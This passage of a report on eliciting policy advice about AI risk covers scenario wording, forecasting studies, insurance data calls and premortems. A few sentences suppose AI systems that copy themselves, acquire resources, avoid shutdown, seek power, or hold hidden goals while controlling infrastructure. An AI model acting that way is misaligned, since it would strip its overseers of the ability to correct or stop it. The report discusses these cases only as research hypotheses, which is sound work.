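Now suppose that criminals use a commercial AI model to empty bank accounts. The courts still work, the victims can sue and the developer can pay, so the developer has a strong reason to put better safeguards on its next model. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability makes more sense to someone whose main worry is malicious use, because people are still there to enforce the law and make the company pay.

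A panel told to assume the race would probably propose treaties, inspections and powers to halt training, and might not mention liability at all, while a panel told to assume the crime wave would probably put liability near the top of its list. An official who saw only one set of proposals could easily mistake the organiser's worries for expert opinion on liability.

Someone who favours liability could object that the race story begins too late to include any caution the law had encouraged earlier, just as assuming a payment halt hides the value of a rule that prevents halts. The AI Futures Project has a partial answer for modest measures, which nobody expects to solve the whole problem. It suggests imagining a scenario in which the measure makes a difference, then asking how likely that scenario is and how far it departs from one's main expectation. It also recommends policies that would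 work in many plausible futures, and writes several scenarios with different starting points for that reason.

The example is a good reason for organisers to choose hypotheses that differ in how the harm comes about. Experts will make much the same proposals for a one-week halt in payments as for a two-week halt, but their proposals will differ if one halt begins with a software fault and the other with a hijacked agent.

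### Ready-made lists

An organiser can steer a panel through the choice of policies and outcomes to ask about, without writing any story. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists, retraining won the most support of six policies. The same economists expected that, under rapid AI progress, the richest tenth of Americans would own 75% of the country's wealth by 2030 and 80% by 2050, a share last seen in 1939. None of the six policies would tax wealth or give the public a stake in AI companies, and the researchers asked only how each would affect growth and labour force participation. A basic income would give poorer people money, but respondents could not record how far it would narrow the wealth gap. The survey therefore doesn't show how retraining compares with policies that were not on the list.

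One advantage of a fixed list is that everyone judges the same items, so the researchers could compare economists with the public. An organiser can keep this advantage by asking for proposals first and showing the list afterwards.

The choice of scenario can steer answers to probability questions just as easily. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts from 37 countries with the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers before revising their own. The study covered 24 risks from an earlier classification of 1,725 documented risks. For each risk in their own field, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming governments and companies continued as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10%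 chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

That finding depends on several choices the researchers made before any expert answered, starting with the categories. A halted payment system could belong under cyberattacks, security vulnerabilities or failures among interacting agents, depending on the cause, so a central bank could not look up how likely the experts thought it was. Harm to AI systems themselves was on the list, but the scale described only harm to people and institutions. Experts found this category hard to rate, and Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to take its low score to mean it is unimportant.

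The definition of a catastrophe also mattered. An event counted if it caused at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. The pilot used a financial threshold of $10 billion, which the researchers raised because some risks already cost more than that every year. They point out that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. An official who hears that experts see a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe needs to know how catastrophe was defined.

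Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts to assume that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against the risks. Under that assumption, the estimated probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%. The researchers kept the description short to avoid suggesting a particular budget, and they acknowledge that different experts may have pictured different policies. A government can therefore learn from the forecast that experts think some policies would help, but not which ones.

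The list of 24 risks did not fully determine what the experts cared about. When all of them could pick three top concerns from the whole list, overreliance on AI ranked eighth. It ranked only twentieth for severity, which specialists in each risk rated.

### Letting experts name the conditions

One remedy is to let the experts propose the conditions and then find out which ones matter. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this between May 2022 and October 2023 and published the results in August 2024. It called the method conditional trees because one event can branch from another.

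The researchers interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each then named events that would change that estimate substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Sometimes they assumed that an earlier event in the tree had happened. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions precise enough for later events to settle. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of the extinction risk would change if it did or did not happen.

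The scoring rests on a simple relationship. Call the feared outcome U and the candidate event C. A consistent forecaster's present estimate has to be the average of the two estimates they would hold later:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U | not C)

The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a worried expert who puts the risk at 25% and the chance of some reassuring event at 20%. The expert's forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their chances, these two forecasts average 25%. A rough score for the event is the expert's expected change in forecast, which is 0.2 × 18.8 plus 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 percentage points. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance that would take the same expert to 95% would be a much greater shock, but the expected change is only about 0.14 points. The Institute uses a more refined measure,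 *value of information*, and states it as a share of what the forecaster would learn from an oracle who knew the final outcome. The first event scores at least 5% on that scale.

The researchers compared 13 of the experts' suggested questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the experts' were on average nine times as informative. Concrete harms from AI made up 20% of the experts' questions and 7% of those on the platforms, where questions were more often about how fast AI was improving.

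The second-highest-scoring question is the closest to the payment example. It concerns whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do one of several things to the population at large, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of people for more than a year. A week-long halt in payments would not count, however much damage it did.

How the organiser defines an event can change whether experts think it raises or lowers the risk. The few experts who considered this question thought extinction more than twice as likely if the event happened. When a reader asked why a warning would not prompt governments to act and so reduce the danger, the Forecasting Research Institute answered that a parallel study had asked about warnings in which AI killed many people or caused great damage. In that study, a group of worried experts with many of the same members thought such warnings would make extinction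 less likely. Only four to six experts answered each question in the trees, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, an organiser who writes "assume a serious AI incident" should expect some experts to plan for a world that has recognised the danger and others for one that is losing control.

The method took more than twenty interviews and a lot of drafting, and the Institute advises others to take only one or two questions from each interview. It also scores events by how much people say they would change their minds, but the experts in the follow-up to the laboratory trial with novices changed theirs less than their earlier answers implied.

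A more basic difficulty for someone who wants policy proposals is that the score measures what would improve a forecast. It deliberately gives little weight to unlikely events, and the interviewers had already excluded any with a probability below 10%, but governments often need plans for unlikely disasters. The researchers also chose the outcome, human extinction, and everything the experts suggested had to bear on it. A central bank could use the same interview method but ask each expert which event would most change their advice. That would produce candidate scenarios without penalising the improbable ones.

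### Putting sceptics and worried experts together

Experts can only suggest conditions that occur to them, so it matters whom the organiser interviews. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together two groups who disagreed. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI took part for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1%, and the worried group's was 25%.

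The format was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Every two weeks, each sceptic had a video call with someone from the worried group. They summarised each other's views, then looked together for events, usually due by 2030, that would change one or both of their minds. Participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas. The researchers selected a total of 33 for ten-minute forecasts, roughly eleven at a time, and chose four for forecasts that took about an hour.

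Mostly different events would change the two groups' views. Worried participants looked to progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Sceptics would be moved by new lethal technologies, or by an AI system caught doing harm in pursuit of power. One of the strongest events for both groups was a finding, by the testing organisation METR or a similar body, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants estimated that learning whether such a finding had been made would close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair. Near-term economic effects hardly mattered to either group, despite the public attention they get.

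An organiser who draws hypotheses from one camp will tend to ask the other camp about something it considers irrelevant. For example, a sceptic told to assume that alignment research has failed may not see why that calls for drastic measures. But the difference between the camps is useful because it provides two hypotheses that a single circle of experts would be unlikely to produce.

Eight weeks of argument barely changed the estimates, which ended at 0.12% and 20%. Some participants attributed their changes to news about AI policy rather than the discussion. But people who disagree widely about the probability may still agree on policy. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. A conditional scenario question would have let such people go straight to proposing policies.

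Rosenberg and colleagues also had a small sample, and they chose which of the 250 ideas went forward, so the organisers still had some influence, though less. The sceptics also had more time to explore the subject, a median of 80 hours against 31. The study appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Saeri and colleagues suggest using the method for disagreements that their Delphi rounds left unresolved. Most of the events are due to be resolved in 2030, when the researchers can check whether people change their views as they predicted.

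### What happened to the climate scenarios

Climate researchers have argued about how to choose and present scenarios for much longer. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, published forty scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and gave none of them a probability. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year that policymakers needed some idea of the odds, and that if specialists declined to estimate them, people who knew less would. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that future emissions depended on choices societies had yet to make, and that the kind of probabilities natural scientists use did not suit them.

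Later experience gives Schneider's warning some support. RCP8.5, a pathway from a newer set, describes emissions that keep rising steeply all century. Its designers meant it as the high end of what could happen without climate policy, but many researchers came to treat it as "business as usual", largely because nobody had labelled it as the high end. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this in *Nature*, arguing that the pathway assumed increasingly implausible growth in coal use. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway the same year, arguing that it had closely matched total emissions since 2005 and so was useful for planning to mid-century.

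Like the climate panel in 2000, the Government Office for Science chose not to assess how likely its five AI scenarios are. A department with time to examine only one will have to guess the odds or pick the most striking, which is probably *Take-Off*, where AI systems with hidden goals control critical infrastructure.

### A checklist for the organiser

1. Write down the decision that the advice will inform and who will make it. Drop any hypothesis in which that person could do nothing, before or after the event.
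2. Before showing experts a scenario, ask several of them which event would most change their advice. Include people who doubt the risk, and keep an unlikely event if the damage would be great.
3. Use at least two hypotheses in which the harm comes about differently.
4. Leave out of the story any policy on which you want an opinion.
5. Say when the story begins, and ask for measures that should have been in place earlier as well as for the response.
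6. Keep a list of the scenarios you rejected, with a line of explanation for each, and let the panel bring one back.
7. If you have a list of policies or risks, show it only after the experts have written their own, and leave space for additions.
8. Judge all the proposals by the same few outcomes, chosen before you know which proposals will do well.
9. Put a rough likelihood on each hypothesis in your own records, even if you keep it from the panel at first, and label any extreme case as extreme when you publish.

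## Wording the assumption

Experts answering the conditional scenario question in the first section must assume that in 2028 an AI agent has halted the national payment system for a week. They also have to decide whose agent it was, which payments stopped, whether anyone saw the halt coming and what rules were in force. Experts will fill these gaps differently, often without noticing, and the organiser will end up comparing answers to different questions. A usable assumption specifies the event and its cause, the date, the scale, the warning time, what AI can do, how widely people use it, and which responses are already in place.

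### An attack described for insurers

One of the most complete assumptions in regular use comes from insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required American insurers to offer businesses cover against terrorism, with the federal government paying most of the losses from a very large attack. Each year, in what is called the *data call*, the Treasury collects figures from the insurers and asks them what a described attack would cost them.

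The US Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) sets its attack scenario at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 10 June 2025. Terrorists seize a fully fuelled cargo jet leaving Dulles airport, near Washington, and blow it up 70 metres above a cluster of data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, with a blast equal to 10 tons of TNT. Buildings within 100 metres collapse, those 100 to 300 metres away suffer 50% damage, and those 300 to 500 metres away suffer 25%. At the same moment, malware disables a large cloud provider across the United States. A quarter of its services return after 18 hours, half after 36 hours, three-quarters after three days and all after seven days.

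Without these details, insurers would have to guess. The Treasury also supplies the coordinates of the explosion, so an insurer can look up which of its customers' buildings stand in each ring. The date falls in the year whose policies the insurers are reporting. The explosion happens on a Tuesday morning, when people are at work, which matters because insurers must assume that 40% of the workers they cover in the zone die. In the 2024 data call's scenario, a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium over Atlanta, so the Treasury specified the wind.

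The 2026 assumption also covers the response to the attack. The government quickly certifies it as terrorism, so the federal programme applies. The US Treasury tells insurers to allow for customers whose backup systems work without the cloud, and to leave out ransom payments and fines. It doesn't name the cloud provider, but tells each insurer to choose the one whose failure would cost it most. An organiser can do the same, because leaving out a detail does little harm if everyone uses the same rule to fill it in.

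The Treasury explains very little about how the terrorists got control of the jet or planted the malware, since the losses would be the same either way. Experts who have to suggest policies need these details, because they can hardly propose a way to keep malware out without knowing how it got in. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that AI disaster scenarios should include plenty of detail about causes and about what might have reduced the harm.

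### A data call for AI

In August 2026 Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and two co-authors proposed that the US government run a similar exercise for AI. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) starts from the problem that insurers price a risk from past losses, and AI catastrophes have none. War games about AI already exist, but they don't systematically estimate what the imagined disasters would cost, which is work that insurers employ people to do.

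The terrorism programme shows that a government can get the answers. Since 2017 the Treasury has required all but the smallest insurers to take part, and at least 90% of them respond. Another company collects the figures and passes them on in anonymous form. The programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion.

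Carpenter and his co-authors recognise that an AI catastrophe might spread across the world and set off others, which a scenario fixed to one place on one morning would miss. They reply that insurers already know how to estimate the damage from a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whether or not AI played a part. This is persuasive for the payment system, since a shop that can't take cards for a week loses the same sales whatever caused the halt. The argument is weaker for an AI system that escapes human control, because insurers have no comparable event to work from.

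The larger limitation for policy advice is that the Treasury asks only for losses. Carpenter and colleagues expect detailed scenarios to make people think of countermeasures, but the benefits they document are mostly a healthier insurance market and better estimates. They give no example of a safety measure that resulted from the eleven data calls so far. A central bank could describe an event the way the Treasury does, but would have to add its own question about what to do.

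### What AI can do, and who uses it

"Assume that AI can manage a bank's cash" could describe a laboratory demonstration that costs more than the staff it would replace, or a product that works as well as they do. The Forecasting Research Institute addressed this ambiguity in its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for economists. It counted a capability as achieved only if an AI system could do the task about as reliably as people who do it for a living, at a computing cost no higher than the pay of a suitable 2025 professional for the same amount of time.

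The scenarios left open how widely companies would use such systems. This made sense because the researchers wanted the economists to judge how capable AI would affect the economy, which depends largely on how fast companies adopt it. But the effect of a week-long halt depends on how many banks let agents send money without a person checking, and the central bank's staff probably know more about that than the panel does. If the organiser leaves adoption open, one expert might design rules for a few experimental agents and another for agents that run every bank in the country.

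An organiser should therefore leave open only what the experts are there to judge.

### The payment halt, rewritten

Even "the payment system" needs a definition. American banks and the Treasury send money through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs. Private alternatives can't carry all the traffic, according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*. An expert who assumes they can will propose much less than one who knows about this limit.

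The table turns the vague question into a usable one. All the details are invented.

| What to settle | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Event and cause | An AI agent has halted the payment system | After a faulty update, a cash-management agent sold by one firm sends the same payments again and again. The central bank shuts down payments between banks to stop it. |
| Date | 2028 | 9 a.m. on Tuesday 28 March 2028, three days before most wages are due |
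| Scale | A week | Payments between banks stop for seven days. Private networks carry a tenth of the usual value. Shops stop taking cards on the third day, and cash machines run out on the fourth. |
| Warning | Not stated | The supplier reports repeated payments at two banks 18 hours before the shutdown |
| What AI can do | Not stated | In normal conditions the agent manages a bank's cash for a whole day as reliably as a human treasurer, for less money |
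| How widely banks use it | Not stated | Thirty of the country's 40 banks use the agent, and 20 of them let it send any sum without a person's approval |
| Responses in place | Not stated | The central bank can disconnect a single bank. Shops do not have to accept offline card payments, and no rule limits what agents may send. |

The organiser can then ask what the central bank should do from the moment of the supplier's report, and what it should have had in place by the end of 2027. The first question is worth asking because 18 hours' warning gives the central bank time to disconnect the two affected banks and telephone the rest. Without warning, it could do little except shut everything down.

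A detail belongs in the assumption if a different value would change any expert's advice. The wage date belongs because a halt just before payday calls for emergency cash, while a halt just after it may not. The organiser can cut the supplier's name and the version number of the update, which would not affect the advice.

### When adopting a policy is also news

Suppose the central bank now wants a policy-conditional forecast of the approval rule for large payments. The obvious wording is "If the central bank adopts the approval rule, how likely is a week-long halt in 2028?" This invites the confusion over causality that Ought warned about, because an expert may take adoption as a sign that agents have been misbehaving and give a higher probability.

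This can make a good policy look harmful. In the invented figures below, there is a 20% chance that agents will be troublesome and an 80% chance that they will behave well. The rule halves the risk in both cases, but the bank is much more likely to adopt it if agents are troublesome.

| | Agents are troublesome (20%) | Agents behave well (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bank adopts the rule | 80% | 10% |
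| Chance of a halt without the rule | 5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a halt with the rule | 2.5% | 0.25% |

The bank adopts the rule in 24% of all cases (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1). Agents are troublesome in two-thirds of those, so an expert who learns that the bank adopted the rule should put the chance of a halt at about 1.75%. If the bank does not adopt the rule, agents are troublesome in only about one case in 19, and the chance of a halt is about 0.7%. An official who compares the two answers will think the rule more than doubles the risk. Averaged across both columns, the rule actually cuts the risk from 1.4% to 0.7%.

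Eva, Shear and Fitelson, in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, distinguish indicative suppositions from subjunctive ones. The indicative "If the bank *has adopted* the rule" prompts the expert to treat the adoption as a discovery and work out what else must be true. The subjunctive "If the bank *were to adopt* the rule" prompts the expert to change that one fact and leave the rest of the world as it is. A policy-maker deciding whether to adopt the rule needs the subjunctive wording.

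Few experts will notice a difference in grammar, so the organiser has to state the assumption explicitly. The Forecasting Research Institute specified in its policy questions that the United States had adopted "exactly one" of the six policies. This wording stops an expert from assuming that a government which introduces a basic income will probably also introduce a job guarantee. It doesn't by itself stop the expert from wondering why the government introduced a basic income.

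For the approval rule, the organiser could give a reason for adoption that tells the expert nothing about the risk: "Assume that the central bank decided at random whether to adopt the rule, that the draw favoured adoption, and that the bank knows no more about AI agents than it does today." The same expert should then estimate the risk assuming the draw went against adoption.

However, the organiser should let the expert count how the public would react to news of the policy, because that reaction is a real effect of adopting it. For example, some people may withdraw cash if they hear that the central bank is preparing for a payment halt. The expert should ignore only what the announcement seems to reveal about the bank's motives.

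The same problem arises with scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute compared economists' forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress, and attributed the equivalent of about 10 million lost American jobs by 2050 to AI. The researchers warn that the gap between the forecasts does not isolate AI's effect, because a world with rapid progress probably differs from one with slow progress in other ways too.

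### Disasters that seem to reduce the risk

Researchers call an AI disaster that comes before a possible catastrophe a *warning shot*. The worried experts who thought extinction less likely after one mostly expected governments to respond, and did not think the deaths themselves would make AI safer.

For example, an expert might put the risk of extinction at 20% today. After a warning shot, they would put it at 10% if governments respond firmly and 35% if they don't, and they think a firm response is 80% likely. Their new estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 35, or 15%. This is lower than today's figure only because the expert expects a firm response. If officials took it as a reason to relax and didn't respond firmly, the expert's estimate would be 35%.

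Experts answering a conditional scenario question may leave out measures they take for granted. If an organiser writes "assume that an AI system has killed 10,000 people" and asks what governments should do, an expert who expects them to halt the training of new models anyway may not propose it, and the expert's list will then lack the most important measure. To prevent this, the organiser can end the description just after the disaster and state that governments have so far done nothing new. If the question asks for a number, the organiser should ask for two estimates, one with a stated response and one without, and ask separately how likely the response is.

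### Supposing something and learning it

Even when an assumption is carefully worded, experts' answers may differ from what they would think if the event took place. Under the standard theory of rational belief, the two should match. An expert who gives an outcome a 30% probability while supposing that an event has happened should also give it 30% after learning that the event has happened, provided nothing else has changed.

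*Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) tested this on Princeton undergraduates. In one of its three experiments, 60 students estimated Bill Clinton's chances of winning various states in the 1992 presidential election. One group watched the experimenter look up whether Clinton had won or lost a state, then estimated the chance of the same result in a second state. Another group made the estimate after only supposing the first state's result. A third group estimated the chance for the second state with no information.

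Students who learned the first result gave an average estimate of 0.64, while those who supposed it gave 0.53. Students with no information gave 0.51, so supposing the result made almost no difference. Those who learned the result were also more accurate. On a scale where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25, they scored 0.18 and the supposing group scored 0.25.

The other two experiments used packs of 20 cards, with an animal and a coloured square on each card. Students saw the whole pack, drew a card, and estimated the chance that, for example, the animal was a dog if the square was green. Those who saw the green square were off by an average of 0.09 in the first of these experiments and 0.13 in the second, while those who only supposed the square was green were off by 0.16 and 0.21. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people may lack the imagination to simulate actually believing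 something, and ask readers whether they could predict their own beliefs if lions turned up in their neighbourhood.

The participants were students answering questions about cards and an old election, and each group had only 20 people. The biosecurity forecasters in the follow-up to the laboratory trial with novices seem to have erred in the opposite direction, because their hypothetical answers implied a bigger change of mind than they made when the results came in. The two studies differ in many ways, but one possible explanation is that the forecasters considered several possible results, which would have encouraged them to give each a different number, while the students supposed one result at a time.

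The Princeton result suggests a risk for proposals too, although neither study involved them. An expert who supposes the payment halt without really imagining it may recommend what the central bank would do in an ordinary week. The organiser can check for this by asking some experts for advice on payment security without giving them a scenario. If their proposals look much like those of the experts who assumed a halt, the assumption has had little effect.

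### Assumptions go out of date

The Forecasting Research Institute's slow scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, but AI had already matched or exceeded several parts of it by December 2026.

| The slow scenario for the end of 2030 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Reached |
| AI does about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours | Probably reached. The best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. |
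| AI rarely finds new and workable solutions to difficult problems | Out of date, at least in mathematics and computer science |
| No car can drive itself everywhere a person can, and household robots still need occasional help | Probably still accurate |

The evidence on software is slightly mixed. When the Institute wrote its survey, the longest software tasks that AI could complete at least half the time took a person a little over two hours. Models have improved a great deal since. But OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its unaided agents completed only 46% of the research tasks that would take its staff two to four hours. Those tasks are probably harder than typical freelance jobs.

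The third row causes more trouble. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades, and credited the main ideas entirely to AI. A scenario can still come true after AI does something it lists as possible, but it contradicts the present if AI has already done something it describes as rare. An organiser who used the slow scenario today would be telling experts to assume that AI will be worse at mathematics in 2030 than it is now. Some experts would ignore that assumption and others would accept it, and a ministry that treated the scenario as its mild case would be planning for weaker AI than already exists.

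The US Treasury avoids this problem by writing a new attack scenario for every data call, as it noted in the Federal Register (2026). But a rise in estimated losses from one year to the next may then come from the new scenario rather than a change in the risk. An organiser who wants to track expert opinion over time could keep one scenario unchanged for comparison and write a new one each time for advice.

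Checking a scenario for outdated details takes an afternoon. Shortly before the panel meets, someone who follows AI closely should go through it sentence by sentence and mark what has already happened or become false. The organiser should then rewrite or remove those sentences and put the date of the check at the top.

The experts' knowledge can be out of date too. The Forecasting Research Institute tested its respondents with multiple-choice questions on the current state of AI, such as how many software developers use it. An organiser could ask a few questions like these and then share the answers, so that everyone has the same facts about current AI before considering the scenario.

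## Getting specific proposals out of the assumption

Experts can agree on every detail of an assumed payment halt and still recommend something as vague as "better oversight of AI agents". To get specific proposals, the organiser needs a procedure that makes vague answers awkward. The premortem, scenario scrutiny and the tabletop exercise all do this to some extent. Researchers have tested the premortem in experiments, mostly with students and small teams. The evidence for the other two comes largely from the accounts of people who use them.

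### Explaining a failure that hasn't happened

Klein's premortem takes place after a team has drawn up a plan and before it starts work.

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everyone works alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they would normally keep quiet about.
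4. Each person reads out one reason, beginning with the project manager, and they keep going round until the list is complete.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

McDermott (2023) gives an example of the silence that the method is meant to break. Klein taught a class at a 2022 conference in Orlando, let the participants study the agenda, and asked for comments on the plan. Nobody spoke, which turned out to be part of the lesson. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but had explained them away.

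Klein's examples show how precise the results can be. On a team building software for military planners of air campaigns, a member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had a much faster shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it. In another organisation, a senior executive blamed the imaginary failure on a lack of time to prepare a business case before an upcoming company review, and the project manager changed the schedule.

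In both cases, someone in the room could supply the remedy as soon as someone else named the cause. On an AI risk panel, often nobody will have a remedy ready, so the organiser shouldn't leave one person to work it out after the session. *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) has the participants themselves judge which failures are at all likely and suggest changes to the plan. According to the Public Health Foundation's *Pre Mortem Analysis*, the exercise takes about an hour and needs a strong facilitator.

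The central bank could use a premortem in two ways. It could treat the country's present arrangements as the plan and the assumed halt as the plan's failure, then ask the experts to explain how the country came to be so badly prepared. Or it could wait until the panel has proposed a measure, then assume that the measure has failed.

Suppose the panel has proposed offline card payments up to a weekly limit. The facilitator announces that it is 4 April 2028, the scheme was in force throughout the halt, and families went hungry anyway. One expert writes that small shops never updated their card readers. Another writes that most households had spent the limit by Thursday, and a third that thieves used the same stolen cards in shop after shop until shopkeepers refused all cards. These reasons are invented, but each points to a detail missing from the proposal, such as who pays for the readers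 or whether the limit rises when a halt lasts more than three days.

### More reasons, and perhaps better ones

Klein's article cites one piece of research, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington in 1989, for the claim that imagining an event has already occurred raises people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out in *The premortem* that this misreports the finding. People who took the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were good.

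The corrected finding is still useful to an organiser, who can throw away bad ideas. It is also about as close as the premortem research comes to comparing the two kinds of question in this report, since one group treated the event as a fact and the other as a possibility. But the participants only explained the event and were not asked what to do about it.

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff looked at quality in an experiment published in 2016. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Every team received the same plan to add a proximity fuse, which goes off near the target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The teams had 45 minutes to list risks and recommend changes.

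A panel of senior academics then scored the results without knowing which method had produced them. They rated each risk for creativity and plausibility, and each change for creativity and usefulness. Items that scored above 70 on both counted as good. The premortem teams found more good risks and recommended more effective changes. They were also better at spotting rare and serious problems that people had missed in the historical project behind the exercise. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on the same research, reports that the premortem beat brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests.

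The changes these teams recommended were better, which is encouraging because they are the closest thing in this research to policy proposals. But the sample was small, since 101 people in teams of that size make 17 to 25 teams. The judges also scored usefulness rather than specificity, so a useful change could score well without specifying who would carry it out.

Other experiments compared the premortem with a stronger method than brainstorming. In one, 72 people from universities reviewed their group's plan for an engineering task, using either a premortem or a method built around the worst-case scenario. The two methods produced about the same number of reasons and solutions, but the ideas fell into different categories. In another, 82 people worked on a complex and unfamiliar plan. This time the premortem produced more reasons than the worst-case method, and groups produced more solutions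 than individuals.

That second result may matter more to an organiser who wants measures. It suggests that people identify causes by assuming failure and remedies through discussion. Experts could therefore write down causes individually, as Klein recommends, and work on the remedies together.

There is also a little evidence from plans that people carried out. In a field experiment, 52 army cadets working in teams planned and completed six timed exercises, half using a premortem and half using the standard military review. The premortem teams committed fewer fouls, were less likely to fixate, and needed no more time. The experiment is a better test than a questionnaire, but the cadets found out within minutes whether a plan worked, while a ministry planning for an AI disaster may wait years and never find out.

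### What people do with the list

Much of the research on premortems measures confidence. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins reported on 178 university students who assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic under one of five conditions. As Collins summarises it, assuming the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

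Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, tried something similar with 53 students and an email about a security breach that gave them five days to change their passwords. Students who did a premortem, in which they assumed the plan had failed, lost more confidence in it than those who assumed it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, it made no difference whether they did the premortem alone or in a group. Keysor and colleagues conclude that a small change of procedure led to better ideas, but they measured only confidence in the plan and understanding of it, and left evaluating the ideas to future studies.

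Lower confidence is useful if it makes a panel revise its proposals, but people don't reliably do that. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that were spending a year making a computer game. The average team listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complicated, with too many levels or branching storylines, yet few teams simplified their games. They seem to have found it easier to think of remedies than to give up something they wanted. Similarly, a bank that profits from its AI agents might propose many remedies for a payment halt without proposing to use fewer agents.

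In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer report another weakness, based on studies with 2,345 people. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined doing badly became less overconfident, especially compared with those who imagined doing well. But they tended to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and they did no more than the others to improve their results.

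These people were explaining their own failures, and an outside expert has less reason to make excuses. The risk is greater if the panel includes the people who would be responsible for the halt. A bank's treasurer may blame the supplier, the supplier may blame the central bank, and each will propose rules for somebody else. One precaution is to ask everyone for at least one cause within their own organisation and a measure it would take.

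Organisations that use the premortem routinely are more enthusiastic. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina, and recommends the method as a best practice. The site's staff credit it with greatly improving their ability to identify risks. This shows that the exercise is practical on real projects, but since every project in the review used a premortem, we can't tell what the teams would have found without one.

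### Does certainty make people more concrete?

Treating an event as certain might produce more detailed reasons as well as more of them. In 2006 Cheryl Wakslak, Yaacov Trope and colleagues published seven experiments on how people think about likely and unlikely events. When the stated probability was low, participants sorted objects into broader categories, preferred general descriptions of activities to specific ones, and divided a stream of behaviour into fewer steps.

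If experts think the same way, a probability question may encourage vague advice. Someone who has just given a payment halt a 1% chance would think of it as a loss of "resilience", while someone who takes it as given would think of card readers and wages. That would be an advantage for the conditional scenario question, but the evidence is indirect. Wakslak and colleagues did not ask anyone to propose a policy. They also varied the probability that participants were told, whereas an expert who assumes a halt may still privately believe it is very unlikely. The Princeton students' election estimates also suggest that supposing an event can fall well short of being certain of it.

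*Prototypical prospection* found that people picture future events as more typical of their kind than past ones, and suggests that this is partly because real history constrains what people remember. An expert asked to imagine a payment halt is therefore likely to describe the standard one, with queues at cash machines and a hooded hacker, and to propose the standard remedies. It might help to have the panel first read an account of a real outage that keeps its unusual details, but nobody has tested whether this improves proposals.

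### Asking what happens next

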